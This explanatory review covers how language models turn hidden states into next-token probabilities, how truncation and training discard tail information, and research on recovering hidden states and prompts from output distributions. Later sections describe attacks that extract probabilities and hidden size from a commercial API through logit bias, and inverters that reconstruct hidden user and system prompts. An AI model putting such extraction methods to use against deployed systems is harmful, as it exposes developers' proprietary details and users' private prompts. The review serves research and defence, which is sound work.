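# Information in low-probability tokens and intermediate reasoning steps of language models

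## What language models output, and what training and decoding discard

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each token, or piece of text, that could come next. Chatbots and coding agents generate text by repeating this operation. A program picks one token from tens or hundreds of thousands of candidates, appends it to the text, discards the rest and runs the model again. Training can also discard information. Some methods keep only the most likely candidates, and others check only the final answer, even when it follows pages of working. Researchers have tried to find out whether the discarded information is useful, with methods that range from mathematical proofs to tests of deployed models.

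### From text to probabilities

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace a single step of generation. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. An operation called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, so the list at the last position can reflect the whole text so far. The list at that position after the last layer is called the final hidden state.

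The model then multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. These probabilities together form the next-token distribution. Only the gaps between logits matter, because softmax ignores a shift that all logits share, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes. A gap of 2 makes one token e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as another, whatever happens elsewhere in the vocabulary.

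For example, a model with a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, might give them logits of 6, 4, 1, −1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits add up to about 462, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the token's probability.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability after top-p at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 87.3% | 0.20 | 88.1% |
| B | 4 | 11.8% | 3.1 | 11.9% |
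| C | 1 | 0.59% | 7.4 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.08% | 10.3 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.22% | 8.9 | 0 |

A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits if the base is 2. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) treats surprisal as the information content of a word in its context. Token A, with probability 0.873, has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.873 = 0.20 bits. Token C, which would come up about once in 170 draws, has a surprisal of 7.4 bits.

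Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability. It describes a position in the text, not a single token, and here it comes to 0.61 bits. C, D and E form the tail of this distribution, and A and B the head. The tail holds 0.9% of the probability but supplies about 12% of the entropy. (How small a probability must be to count as low differs from study to study.)

Tail tokens are not unusual in a long text. If every position looked like this one, plain random sampling would put about nine of them in a 1,000-token response. A response can also be improbable even when every token in it is likely. For example, a run of 100 A's has a probability of about one in 800,000. Meister and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A hundred heads is the most likely single sequence of a hundred flips, but it would still be surprising. A rare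 output, meaning a whole response or a kind of behaviour that a model seldom produces, is therefore different from a low-probability token, and can be made up of tokens that are each fairly likely.

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution, p, lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

KL divergence weights each token's log probability ratio by the token's probability under p, so low-probability tokens usually contribute little. Lowering the logit of C from 1 to 0 reduces its probability from 0.59% to 0.22%, but the divergence between the old distribution and the new one is only 0.003 bits. However, the divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under p.

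Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model has received one of two equally likely hidden instructions, and the only effect at this position is that same change in C's logit. An observer needs 1 bit of information to identify the instruction. One randomly drawn token supplies about 0.0006 bits on average, while the exact probabilities supply the whole bit because they differ between the two instructions.

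### Picking a token

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two steps. The decoder first forms a distribution, which may differ from the model's, and then picks a token from it. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on the most likely token, so in the example the output is always A. Plain sampling draws at random from the model's own distribution. The decoder can also divide every logit by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 2 raises the probability of C from 0.59% to 5.4%, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

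Truncation sampling removes unlikely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and draws from those. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, give formal definitions of the usual rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2 only A and B survive, and with k = 3 C does too.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the shortest list from the top that adds up to at least p. At 0.95, A alone falls short with 87.3%, and A and B together reach 99.1%. C, D and E go.
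- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the likeliest token's. A fraction of 0.05 puts the bar at 4.4%, which only A and B clear. A fraction of 0.005 puts it at 0.44% and lets C through.

The tokens that truncation removes are not always very unlikely. Top-p at 0.85 would keep only A and remove B, which has a probability of 11.8%. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that top-p can remove words with a probability of up to 1 − p, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000. Developers accept the loss because one bad draw from the tail can spoil a whole text.

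Truncation is common in current models, though not universal. Xiaomi's *Model Hyperparameters* (2026) lists a fixed top-p of 0.95 for MiMo-V2.6 models in thinking mode, and the system overrides any other value a user requests. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) collects published settings for several models. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 combine a top-p of 0.95 with a top-k of 20 and 64 respectively. Mistral Small 3.2 uses no truncation, but its temperature of 0.15 almost eliminates the tail anyway (C would come up about three times in a quadrillion draws). These recommendations are not always carefully thought out. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel, a user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, noticed that the page for Qwen3.6 gave two different sets of settings for the same kind of task, one with a top-p of 0.95 and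 the other with no top-p cut.

### Chain of thought, distillation and RLVR

A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. When a model works through a sum line by line, each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and every later step can use it. Researchers usually divide a chain of thought into reasoning steps, most often sentences. Developers now routinely train reasoning models to write one, and users cannot always switch it off. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, thinking before the answer is always on in those models. OpenAI offers no setting without reasoning for GPT-6 Astra. Users cannot always read the reasoning either. Anthropic encrypts the thinking of Claude Fable 5.2, so it does not appear in a transcript.

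Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher generated or from the teacher's next-token distributions. Training on distributions typically lowers the KL divergence between teacher and student at every position, which gives the student a target for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single right answer. However, these distributions are hard to store at scale. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that the full teacher probabilities for a trillion tokens would take up 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary.

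Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without giving it worked solutions to copy. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, as in *CPMobius* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RLVR, notes that the method checks the answer but not the steps that led to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may solve a mathematics problem and still miss the reward because it formatted the answer in an unexpected way.

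### Where information drops out

Generation and training discard something at five points:

1. Truncation. The decoder sets the tail to zero. In the example of the hidden instruction, that destroys everything an observer could have used. A stays 7.4 times as likely as B under both instructions, so after top-p at 0.95 the distribution is 88.1% and 11.9% either way.
2. The drawing of a single token. One token enters the text and the probabilities of all the others do not. The next step receives only the drawn token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, as *N-GRPO* (2026) sets out.
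3. One-hot training targets. Ordinary training on text maximises the probability of the token that actually occurred, an objective that *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) writes out in full. The target is 1 for that token and 0 for every other. If the text continues with C, the loss is 7.4 bits, whether or not B would have done just as well. Over many texts this partly evens out, since similar passages continue in different ways. Rare continuations need a great deal of text before it does.
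4. Top-k distillation. To save storage, developers keep only the teacher's highest probabilities and treat the rest as zero. With two probabilities per position, C leaves no trace in the student's target. Anshumann and colleagues add that when the true next word of the text lies in the teacher's tail, this method throws away the true word as well.
5. Rewards that score only the answer. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most 1 bit about a response, however long, and only 0.47 bits if the model succeeds nine times in ten. It gives no direct information about which reasoning steps helped, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. Process rewards, which score the steps one by one, would provide some, but they come from a second trained model that can be biased and that training can learn to exploit.

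Hydari and Iqbal explain that the model's computation is deterministic under controlled conditions. Anyone who has the model and the full text can therefore run it again and recover every probability that the decoder ignored. Attention also lets the model use intermediate results from earlier positions when it processes later ones. Outsiders often have less access. A post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message indicating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

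In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models could use the information that sampling discards, without retraining them. Their method still samples a token, but the model's next input blends that token's embedding with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by probability. The average counts for more when the entropy is high. On four benchmarks in mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, coding and science, the method matched or beat ordinary sampling in all 16 combinations of model and task, by 1.8 percentage points on average. Feeding back only the weighted average, without extra weight on the sampled token, usually made results worse, in one case by 22.9 points.

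The gain is modest, and on two of the benchmarks the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers reported each method's best configuration and theirs had an extra parameter to tune. The gain is also weak evidence about tails. With that parameter set to 1, as it was for the other two benchmarks, C would make up less than 0.1% of the blend in the five-token example, so any improvement probably came from runners-up like B.

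### Four questions about "information"

When a study finds information in unlikely tokens or in reasoning steps, the word can refer to an answer to any of these questions:

- What does an output reveal about the input? The probability of C, for instance, identified the hidden instruction.
- What does it reveal about the model? Probabilities depend on what training has done to the network, so they may contain traces of its training data, or of behaviour that it seldom shows.
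- What does it reveal about whether the answer will be right? High entropy in the middle of a calculation might go along with mistakes.
- Does the model's later behaviour depend on it?

A reliable association is enough to answer the questions about input, model and correctness, and mutual information is a natural way to measure it. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, which means changing the token or deleting the step, letting the model continue, and comparing the results. The two approaches can easily give different answers. The probability of C identifies which instruction the model received, but under either instruction the next token will be A or B about 99 times in 100, and the text that follows may be the same. Removing a reasoning step may also change the final answer even if every token in the step has a surprisal close to zero.

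## Mathematical results on what unlikely tokens can carry

Some theorists treat the tail of a next-token distribution mainly as error, as probability that training wrongly spreads over tokens that could never come next and that a decoder should remove. Others start from the fact that a model computes every probability from the same final hidden state, so even a low probability gives information about that state. Both views can be right, because a probability can be an inaccurate estimate for the language and still be accurate evidence of what the model computed.

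### The tail as smoothing

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* explains why training might produce an unreliable tail. The training loss grows without limit as the model's probability for the token that actually came next approaches zero. A model that cannot tell exactly which tokens are impossible does best to hedge and give every token a little probability. The paper describes the result as a mixture:

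model's distribution = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × smoothing distribution.

The smoothing distribution is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1, for example at least 0.8. Truncation is then an attempt to undo the smoothing, which is why it is called "desmoothing".

Suppose λ is 0.8, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the smoothing is exactly uniform. Smoothing adds only 0.0004 percentage points to each token's probability, but one draw in five comes from the smoothing distribution and is usually nonsense. The paper uses a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its data, to show how such a draw spoils the text after it. With uniform smoothing, the model writes coherent text until it draws a word that never followed the previous four in its data. It then has no counts to predict from, so the rest of the text is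 gibberish.

The paper derives two principles. A token with a high probability must be genuine, so the decoder should keep it. And where every token has a low probability, the decoder should remove only those that are low compared with the rest. Top-p breaks the first principle. After "Donald", OpenAI's early model GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 0.95 removes everything else. The paper's alternative, η-sampling, keeps each token whose probability exceeds

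η = min(ε, √ε × exp(−h)),

where h is the entropy in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and ε is a small constant, such as 0.0009. In the five-token example from the previous section, this puts the threshold at 0.09%. C and E survive, although top-p at 0.95 removed them, and only D goes.

The mixture is an idealisation, and its details don't match practice well. With the numbers above, any token with a probability over 0.0004% would be genuine, but an ε of 0.0009 sets the threshold at 0.09%, which is 225 times as high. If such thresholds improve text, the errors they remove must be much more concentrated than near-uniform smoothing would make them.

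The paper also assumes that high-entropy distributions contain less smoothing, which it describes as probably its most tenuous assumption. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, found something closer to the opposite by comparing the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models, with the actual next-token frequencies in their public training data. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the largest model's error tended to increase with the entropy of the data (rank correlation 0.81). In the examples Izzo lists, the model spread its probability too widely. After one frequent markup tag, the next-token distribution had an entropy of 3.86 nats in the data and 6.88 nats in the model's predictions.

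However, some of this spreading is sensible. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the data, so the observed frequencies put all the probability on the one word that followed it. The model spreads its probability over many words, which is surely closer to how English speakers would continue the phrase.

Human writers regularly pick tokens from the low-probability tail, which suggests that the tail is not mostly junk. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside common cutoffs. Top-k at 10 excluded about 18% of these tokens, and top-p at 0.9 excluded about 8%. In a separate analysis of GPT-2, the cutoffs excluded content words disproportionately. The exclusion rate closely tracks the share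 of probability that a cutoff removes. For instance, top-p at 0.95 removed 4% of the models' probability and 4.7% of the writers' tokens.

So the tail as a whole has about the right amount of probability, at least on average, which is evidence against heavy smoothing. But a model could still divide that probability badly among the individual tokens.

### What a threshold guarantees

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove a result that does not depend on the shape of the errors. Suppose a model never gives a token less than e^(−δ) times its true probability. If δ is 0.01, that means at least 99% of it. The argument then takes three steps:

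1. Underestimation can remove at most 1% of the total probability, because each token loses at most 1% of its own share.
2. Probabilities sum to 1, so any excess on one token must come from the others. No token can exceed its true probability by more than one percentage point.
3. A token to which the model gives more than 1% must therefore have a true probability above zero.

In general, truncation at a threshold of 1 − e^(−δ) or higher removes every token whose true probability is zero, but it also removes valid tokens. A 1% threshold removes C, D and E from the five-token example, even if the model's probabilities for them are exactly right.

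The bound covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability lands on one token, so it requires a very accurate model. The theorem guarantees that an ε of 0.0009 is safe only if the model gives every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. If the model sometimes gives a token half its true probability, the safe threshold rises to 50%, and at most one token can remain. Even in the best-fitting fifth of Izzo's sample, the model and the data could differ by up to 0.56 percentage points, about six times an ε of 0.0009. The theorem shows why a threshold can work, but the thresholds in use are too low for its guarantee to apply.

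It is also unclear what a token's "true" probability is. Finlayson and colleagues use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. Online, almost any token can occasionally follow any other, if only through a typo, so a guarantee that a token's true probability is above zero means little. But the same proof also gives a minimum for the true probability. If the model overestimates no token's probability by more than one percentage point, a token it assigns 5% has a true probability of at least 4%.

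### The softmax bottleneck

A probability threshold cannot keep an unlikely token while removing a likelier one. Finlayson and colleagues do this by using a limitation of the output layer, which computes each token's logit by multiplying the hidden state by that token's row of the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the hidden state has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

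This limitation is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) describes it using a table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank of the table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. If the hidden state has d numbers and the rank is greater than d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is. The paper hypothesises that natural language has a high rank.

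The five-token example becomes a complete output layer with d = 2 if the token vectors are A (3, 0), B (2, 0), C (0, 1), D (0, −1) and E (0, 0). The hidden state (2, 1) then produces the same logits as before: 6, 4, 1, −1 and 0. The logits of C and D are always opposite, and the logit of E is always 0, so E can never be less likely than both. Suppose that in some context the next token is C half the time, D half the time and never E. The model's best approximation gives C, D and E a probability of about a third each, so no probability threshold can exclude E while keeping C and D.

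The token vectors can. When training has minimised the loss, the average token vector is the same whether the model's probabilities or the true ones supply the weights:

Σᵢ p̂ᵢwᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢ*wᵢ,

where p̂ᵢ is the model's probability for token i, pᵢ* the true one and wᵢ the token's vector. This narrows down what the true distribution could be. If every distribution with the right average gives a token some probability, the token is valid, however unlikely the model makes it.

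In the example, the average is (0, 0). A distribution of half C and half D has the same average, so E may be an error. But a distribution with only E also averages (0, 0), so this test alone can't rule out that C and D are errors. Finlayson and colleagues add the assumption behind the threshold theorem, that the model underestimates no token's probability by more than a set factor. With a factor of 1.9, the true probability of E is at most 63%. C and D must make up nearly all the rest, in equal amounts so that their vectors cancel. The combined test therefore accepts C and D and rejects E.

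For text that begins with "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives "Swift" a probability of 43%. The method rejects the fragment "Sw", at 0.22%, which probably scores that high because its vector is similar to that of "Swift". It accepts the surnames "Hanson" and "Hicks" at 0.17%. It keeps only tokens that it can prove valid, so it also rejects "Lee" and "Martin", even though they are valid surnames.

The method improved generated text only slightly. At settings close to greedy decoding, it beat η-sampling on all four sizes of GPT-2 by 1.8 to 2.8 points on MAUVE, a 0-to-100 measure of similarity to human text. With each method at its best setting, neither scored consistently higher, and human judges only slightly preferred the new one. The full calculation took more than a minute, so the researchers approximated it with about 20 constraints instead of roughly a thousand. Adding constraints back raised the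 score, which suggests that the bottleneck causes some of GPT-2's errors.

More recent results suggest that the bottleneck is less restrictive. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a hidden state of two numbers is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size, if the token vectors are suitable. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even random token vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens at once. The errors that the bottleneck makes unavoidable can then be confined to the tail, where truncation removes many of them.

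Izzo also tested the high-rank hypothesis by fitting logits of rank 2,560, the hidden size of a mid-sized Pythia model, to about 84,000 distributions from the training data. The fit was close, and much better than that of any trained Pythia model, so the bottleneck alone does not explain why these models smooth as much as they do. But fitting these distributions was easier than training a model. Half of them had an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, which means that one token usually dominated, and the fit had to cover only 84,000 contexts, compared with about 300 billion predictions in training.

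Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does harm mainly during training. After each prediction, training computes a correction for every logit and passes the corrections back through the unembedding matrix to the rest of the network. In five model families, 95–99% of the correction, measured by its norm, is lost at this step. The lost part consists of logit changes that no change in the hidden state could produce, so the figure is largely a restatement of the bottleneck.

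Their training experiments are more informative, although neither isolates the effect. In the first, eight models with the same 4,096-dimensional network differed only in the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with rank 32 reached after about 11 billion. However, a low rank limits what a model can express as well as how it learns. In the second, each text was a single repeated token, a pattern the model could easily express, yet it learned the pattern less well as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 tokens to 131,072. But each token also appeared less often, about 300 times with the largest vocabulary compared with about 40,000 with the smallest.

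### Recovering the hidden state from the probabilities

The bottleneck also works in an observer's favour. If tens of thousands of probabilities depend on a few thousand numbers, a modest selection of the probabilities should reveal those numbers. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that it does. Choose any token r as a reference. For every other token i,

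ln(pᵢ/pᵣ) = zᵢ − zᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h,

where h is the hidden state. The denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens and cancels. Each log-ratio is thus a linear equation in the d unknown numbers of the hidden state. Two tokens give one equation, and d + 1 tokens give d, which is enough to solve for h and then calculate every other probability.

This works only if the equations are independent, meaning that none of the d differences wᵢ − wᵣ is a linear combination of the others. Someone who does not know the token vectors cannot solve the equations, but the d log-ratios still contain the whole hidden state, as an unknown invertible linear transformation of it. That is enough for some purposes, including recovering hidden prompts.

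The five-token model shows what the condition means. Here are its probabilities for two hidden states:

| Token | Vector | Hidden state (2, 1) | Hidden state (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| B | (2, 0) | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.59% | 0.08% |
| D | (0, −1) | 0.08% | 0.59% |
| E | (0, 0) | 0.22% | 0.22% |

A and B each have the same probability in both cases, while C and D swap probabilities. The KL divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.010 nats. Top-2 truncation removes the difference, as truncation removed the hidden instruction in the previous section.

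A, C and E are enough to recover the hidden state. The log-ratio of A to E is 6, which is three times the first number, so that number is 2. The log-ratio of C to E is the second number, 1 or −1. The three tokens A, B and E are not enough. Both of their equations involve only the first number, so the full-rank condition fails.

If the vector of A is changed to (3, 0.1), the logit of A becomes 6.1 for the first hidden state and 5.9 for the second, and the probabilities of A, B and E are enough to determine the hidden state. The log-ratio of B to E is 4, so the first number in the hidden state is 2. The log-ratio of A to E is 6.1 or 5.9, and subtracting 3 × 2 leaves 0.1 or −0.1, which is a tenth of the second number. The probabilities of C and D can then be calculated from the hidden state, so in exact arithmetic they add no information.

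### How precision and truncation limit recovery

Real probabilities come with rounding errors. In the modified example, the second number of the hidden state is

h₂ = 10 × ln(p_A/p_E) − 15 × ln(p_B/p_E),

so a small error in a log-ratio becomes 10 or 15 times larger. For the hidden state (2, −1), suppose an observer sees the probabilities rounded to a tenth of a percent: 86.2% for A, 12.9% for B and 0.2% for E. The calculation gives −1.84 when the right answer is −1. C and D, rounded in the same way to 0.1% and 0.6%, give −0.90, because their log-ratio is twice the second number and needs no amplification. Tail tokens that are redundant in theory can therefore be the better source in practice.

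Similar problems occur in real models. Nazir and colleagues got better results with d + 100 random tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first d had nearly dependent vectors. Cho, Sakai and colleagues deleted more than 30% of the dimensions of the output vectors in several older models with little effect on the distributions (*Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, 2024). A number in the hidden state that acts through such a dimension barely changes the probabilities, so an observer would need to know them very precisely to recover the number.

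In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) extracted probabilities from a commercial service that showed only the top few tokens but let users add a bias to chosen logits. Their first formula was numerically unstable because the biased tokens took up almost all the probability. They fixed this by comparing each biased token with the most likely unbiased token, though each query then recovered one fewer token's probability.

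The same study confirms that the low-rank theorem holds for deployed models. The researchers collected many full distributions from open models and found that the number of independent directions fell off sharply at the known hidden size. The same test put the hidden size of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Once someone had enough full distributions from a model to work out the space they occupy, they would need about 800 queries to recover a new distribution completely, instead of 20,000. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the approach from single next tokens to longer sequences, again using only a model's outputs.

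Truncation reduces the information available to an observer. It preserves the ratios between the tokens it keeps, so k surviving tokens give k − 1 equations. Top-k at 50 gives 49, and greedy decoding gives none. In the five models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested, top-p at 0.95 kept 211 tokens on average, but determining the hidden state of GPT-2 XL, one of the five, requires 1,601. A set of tokens large enough for the theorem will usually include many that a decoder would remove. A truncated distribution can still help an observer choose between a few known possibilities. In the modified example, top-2 gives A a probability of 89.1% for one hidden state and 87.0% for the other.

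KL divergence can also make two hidden states look more alike than they are. In the original example, the states (3, 1) and (3, −1) are as far apart as (2, 1) and (2, −1), but the divergence between their distributions is only 0.0006 nats, because A and B take up even more of the probability. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove the corresponding result for whole models. If two models produce exactly the same distributions and satisfy a full-rank condition, an invertible linear map connects their hidden states. If the distributions are merely close, there may be no such map. They construct pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence where no linear map turns the hidden states of one into those of the other. They also trained image classifiers on the same pictures, and these performed about equally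 well with quite different internal representations. A student can therefore match its teacher's distributions closely without sharing the teacher's hidden states, which makes it harder to use output geometry to explain how traits pass between models.

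## Reconstructing hidden prompts from output probabilities

If a language model's output contains information about its prompt, it should be possible to reconstruct at least part of the prompt from the output. Researchers call this inversion. They give a second program, the inverter, only the target model's output and score how much of the hidden prompt it reconstructs. Successful reconstruction shows that the information was in the output, but the scores are lower bounds because a better inverter might recover more. They do not show whether the target model itself uses the information.

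### The first inverter

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) began *Language Model Inversion* with a small test on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a close synonym, then compared the next-token distributions before and after the swap. The KL divergence between the two distributions fell towards zero further along in the text. But when they stored the probabilities as 16-bit numbers and counted the bits that differed, many still differed far from the swap. They concluded that much of the information about earlier words remains in low-probability tokens, which have little effect on KL divergence.

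The test shows that the distribution still depends on a word that has almost stopped affecting what the model is likely to write next. But the number of changed bits is a poor guide to where the information is, because it counts a change in the last binary digit the same as any other. Softmax adds another problem. If only the most likely token's logit changes, the denominator changes too and rescales every other probability, so a small change in that logit can flip thousands of bits across the low-probability tokens.

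For the main experiment, the researchers trained a network with 222 million parameters to reconstruct a prompt from the single next-token distribution that follows it. The prompts came from a collection of 2.33 million instructions, with 1% held out for testing. Given distributions from Llama 2 7B, the network recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly. Its token F1, which measures how many tokens the reconstructed and original prompts share, was 78 out of 100, and its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences they share, was 59.

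On the chat version of the model, exact recovery was 23%. A similar inverter that saw only one text output from the chat model recovered no prompts exactly, although its token F1 was still 65. This failure reflects the limits of that inverter more than the limits of text. Nazir and colleagues list results for a later text-only method that uses about 64 outputs per prompt. It recovered 21% of the chat model's prompts and 41% of the base model's, more than Morris and colleagues recovered from the base model's probabilities. An inverter can therefore learn more from one distribution than from one text output, but many text outputs can make up the difference.

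Some of the reconstructed text also comes from what the inverter learned about prompts in training. One hidden prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The inverter produced a question with the same structure about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. In a test on prompts with personal details, it got the country right at least 75% of the time but the surname less than 2% of the time. Exact recovery from the chat model also fell to 8% on code prompts and 7% on conversational prompts, both of which differed from the training data.

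### Which tokens the inverter needs

Morris and colleagues ran three tests that bear on the tail, and they seem to disagree.

In the first, they truncated the distributions with top-k or top-p before passing them to the inverter. Recovery was poor unless almost the whole distribution was kept, which they took as a sign of significant information in the tail. But they had trained the inverter only on complete distributions, so it may have failed because truncated ones differed from its training data. Their temperature results suggest that this mismatch matters. Changing the temperature only rescales the logits, which in exact arithmetic destroys no information about the prompt, yet the inverter did worse at every temperature other than 1.

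The second was a redaction test. The researchers kept only the k largest probabilities, the k smallest or a random k, and replaced the others with an average value. The largest helped most, and the smallest were only slightly more useful than a random set. A random set is itself nearly all tail, so this small difference doesn't imply that the tail contains little information. For example, 1,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 include, on average, only 31 of the 1,000 most likely. The better results with the largest probabilities show that this inverter relied more on a likely token than on an unlikely one. The test can't show how much a different inverter could get from the tail, and the problem of unfamiliar inputs applies here too.

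The third test avoids that problem. In a smaller setup, the researchers trained a new inverter for each level of truncation:

| Likeliest tokens kept | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, but an inverter given only those lost almost half its BLEU score. This is the best evidence in the paper that unlikely tokens are useful. Still, the table probably understates how much information the most likely tokens carry. Ten probabilities must carry more information than one, yet the inverter scored the same with either, so it apparently never learned to use such sparse inputs. The low-rank theorem from the previous section implies that 10,000 exact probabilities already determine the rest, so the last 22,000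 can only have made the same information easier to extract.

Nazir and colleagues' inverter uses only the probabilities of the random set of d + 100 tokens described in the previous section. For Llama 2 7B, that is about 4,200 tokens, or 13% of the vocabulary. Given one distribution per prompt, it recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for the older inverter, which used the whole vocabulary. In the redaction test, random sets had been of little use until they were nearly complete. The main difference is that the new inverter received the same tokens throughout training and could learn what each one's probability indicated about the prompt.

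A random 13% of the vocabulary is unlikely to include most of the most likely tokens, so tail probabilities must be enough for nearly all the recovery that these inverters achieve. The head may contain largely the same information, since both parts of the distribution come from the same hidden state.

### Reading more generation steps

The compression let Nazir and colleagues give their inverter a whole series of distributions, one for each token of the response. Exact recovery of the chat model's prompts then rose well above the earlier results:

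| Method | Generation steps read | Prompts like the training data | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, best version | 1 | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Text-only method | text, no probabilities | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| Nazir and colleagues | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues, trained on 16 steps | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| Same inverter | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% |
| Nazir and colleagues, trained on 32 steps | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% |

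The paper's headline results are increases from 23% to 51% on familiar kinds of prompts and from 17% to 60% on code. The 17% baseline is from the text-only method, which had no access to probabilities. The one-step version is about as good as the older inverter on familiar prompts and worse than the older inverter's best version on code, so the improvement comes from the additional steps rather than from better use of the tail within each step.

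The extra steps also reveal the response itself, because the researchers used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Chat models often restate the question. When asked to write a Python script that finds the average of numbers stored in an array, Llama 2 Chat began by introducing a simple Python script that does this. Such a restatement can easily run past the sixteenth token, which may be why recovery on code more than doubled when the same inverter read 32 steps. Code was also the only test set where the chat model's prompts were easier to recover than the base model's.

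In other cases, the distributions seem to have revealed words that the response did not repeat. For example, the inverter became confident of "felt" at a step where the model wrote "have". Measuring how often this happens would require training a second inverter on only the text of the same responses. The text-only method in the table is not quite that control, because it uses a different set of outputs.

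An inverter trained on 16 steps and reading 32 recovered 33% of familiar prompts and 22% of code prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct, compared with 45% and 57% from Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough training in safety and instruction-following makes it harder to invert. But they also trained the Llama 3 inverter for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, which could explain part of the gap. System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, the inverter's BLEU scores were 8 and 11, compared with 79 for ordinary prompts.

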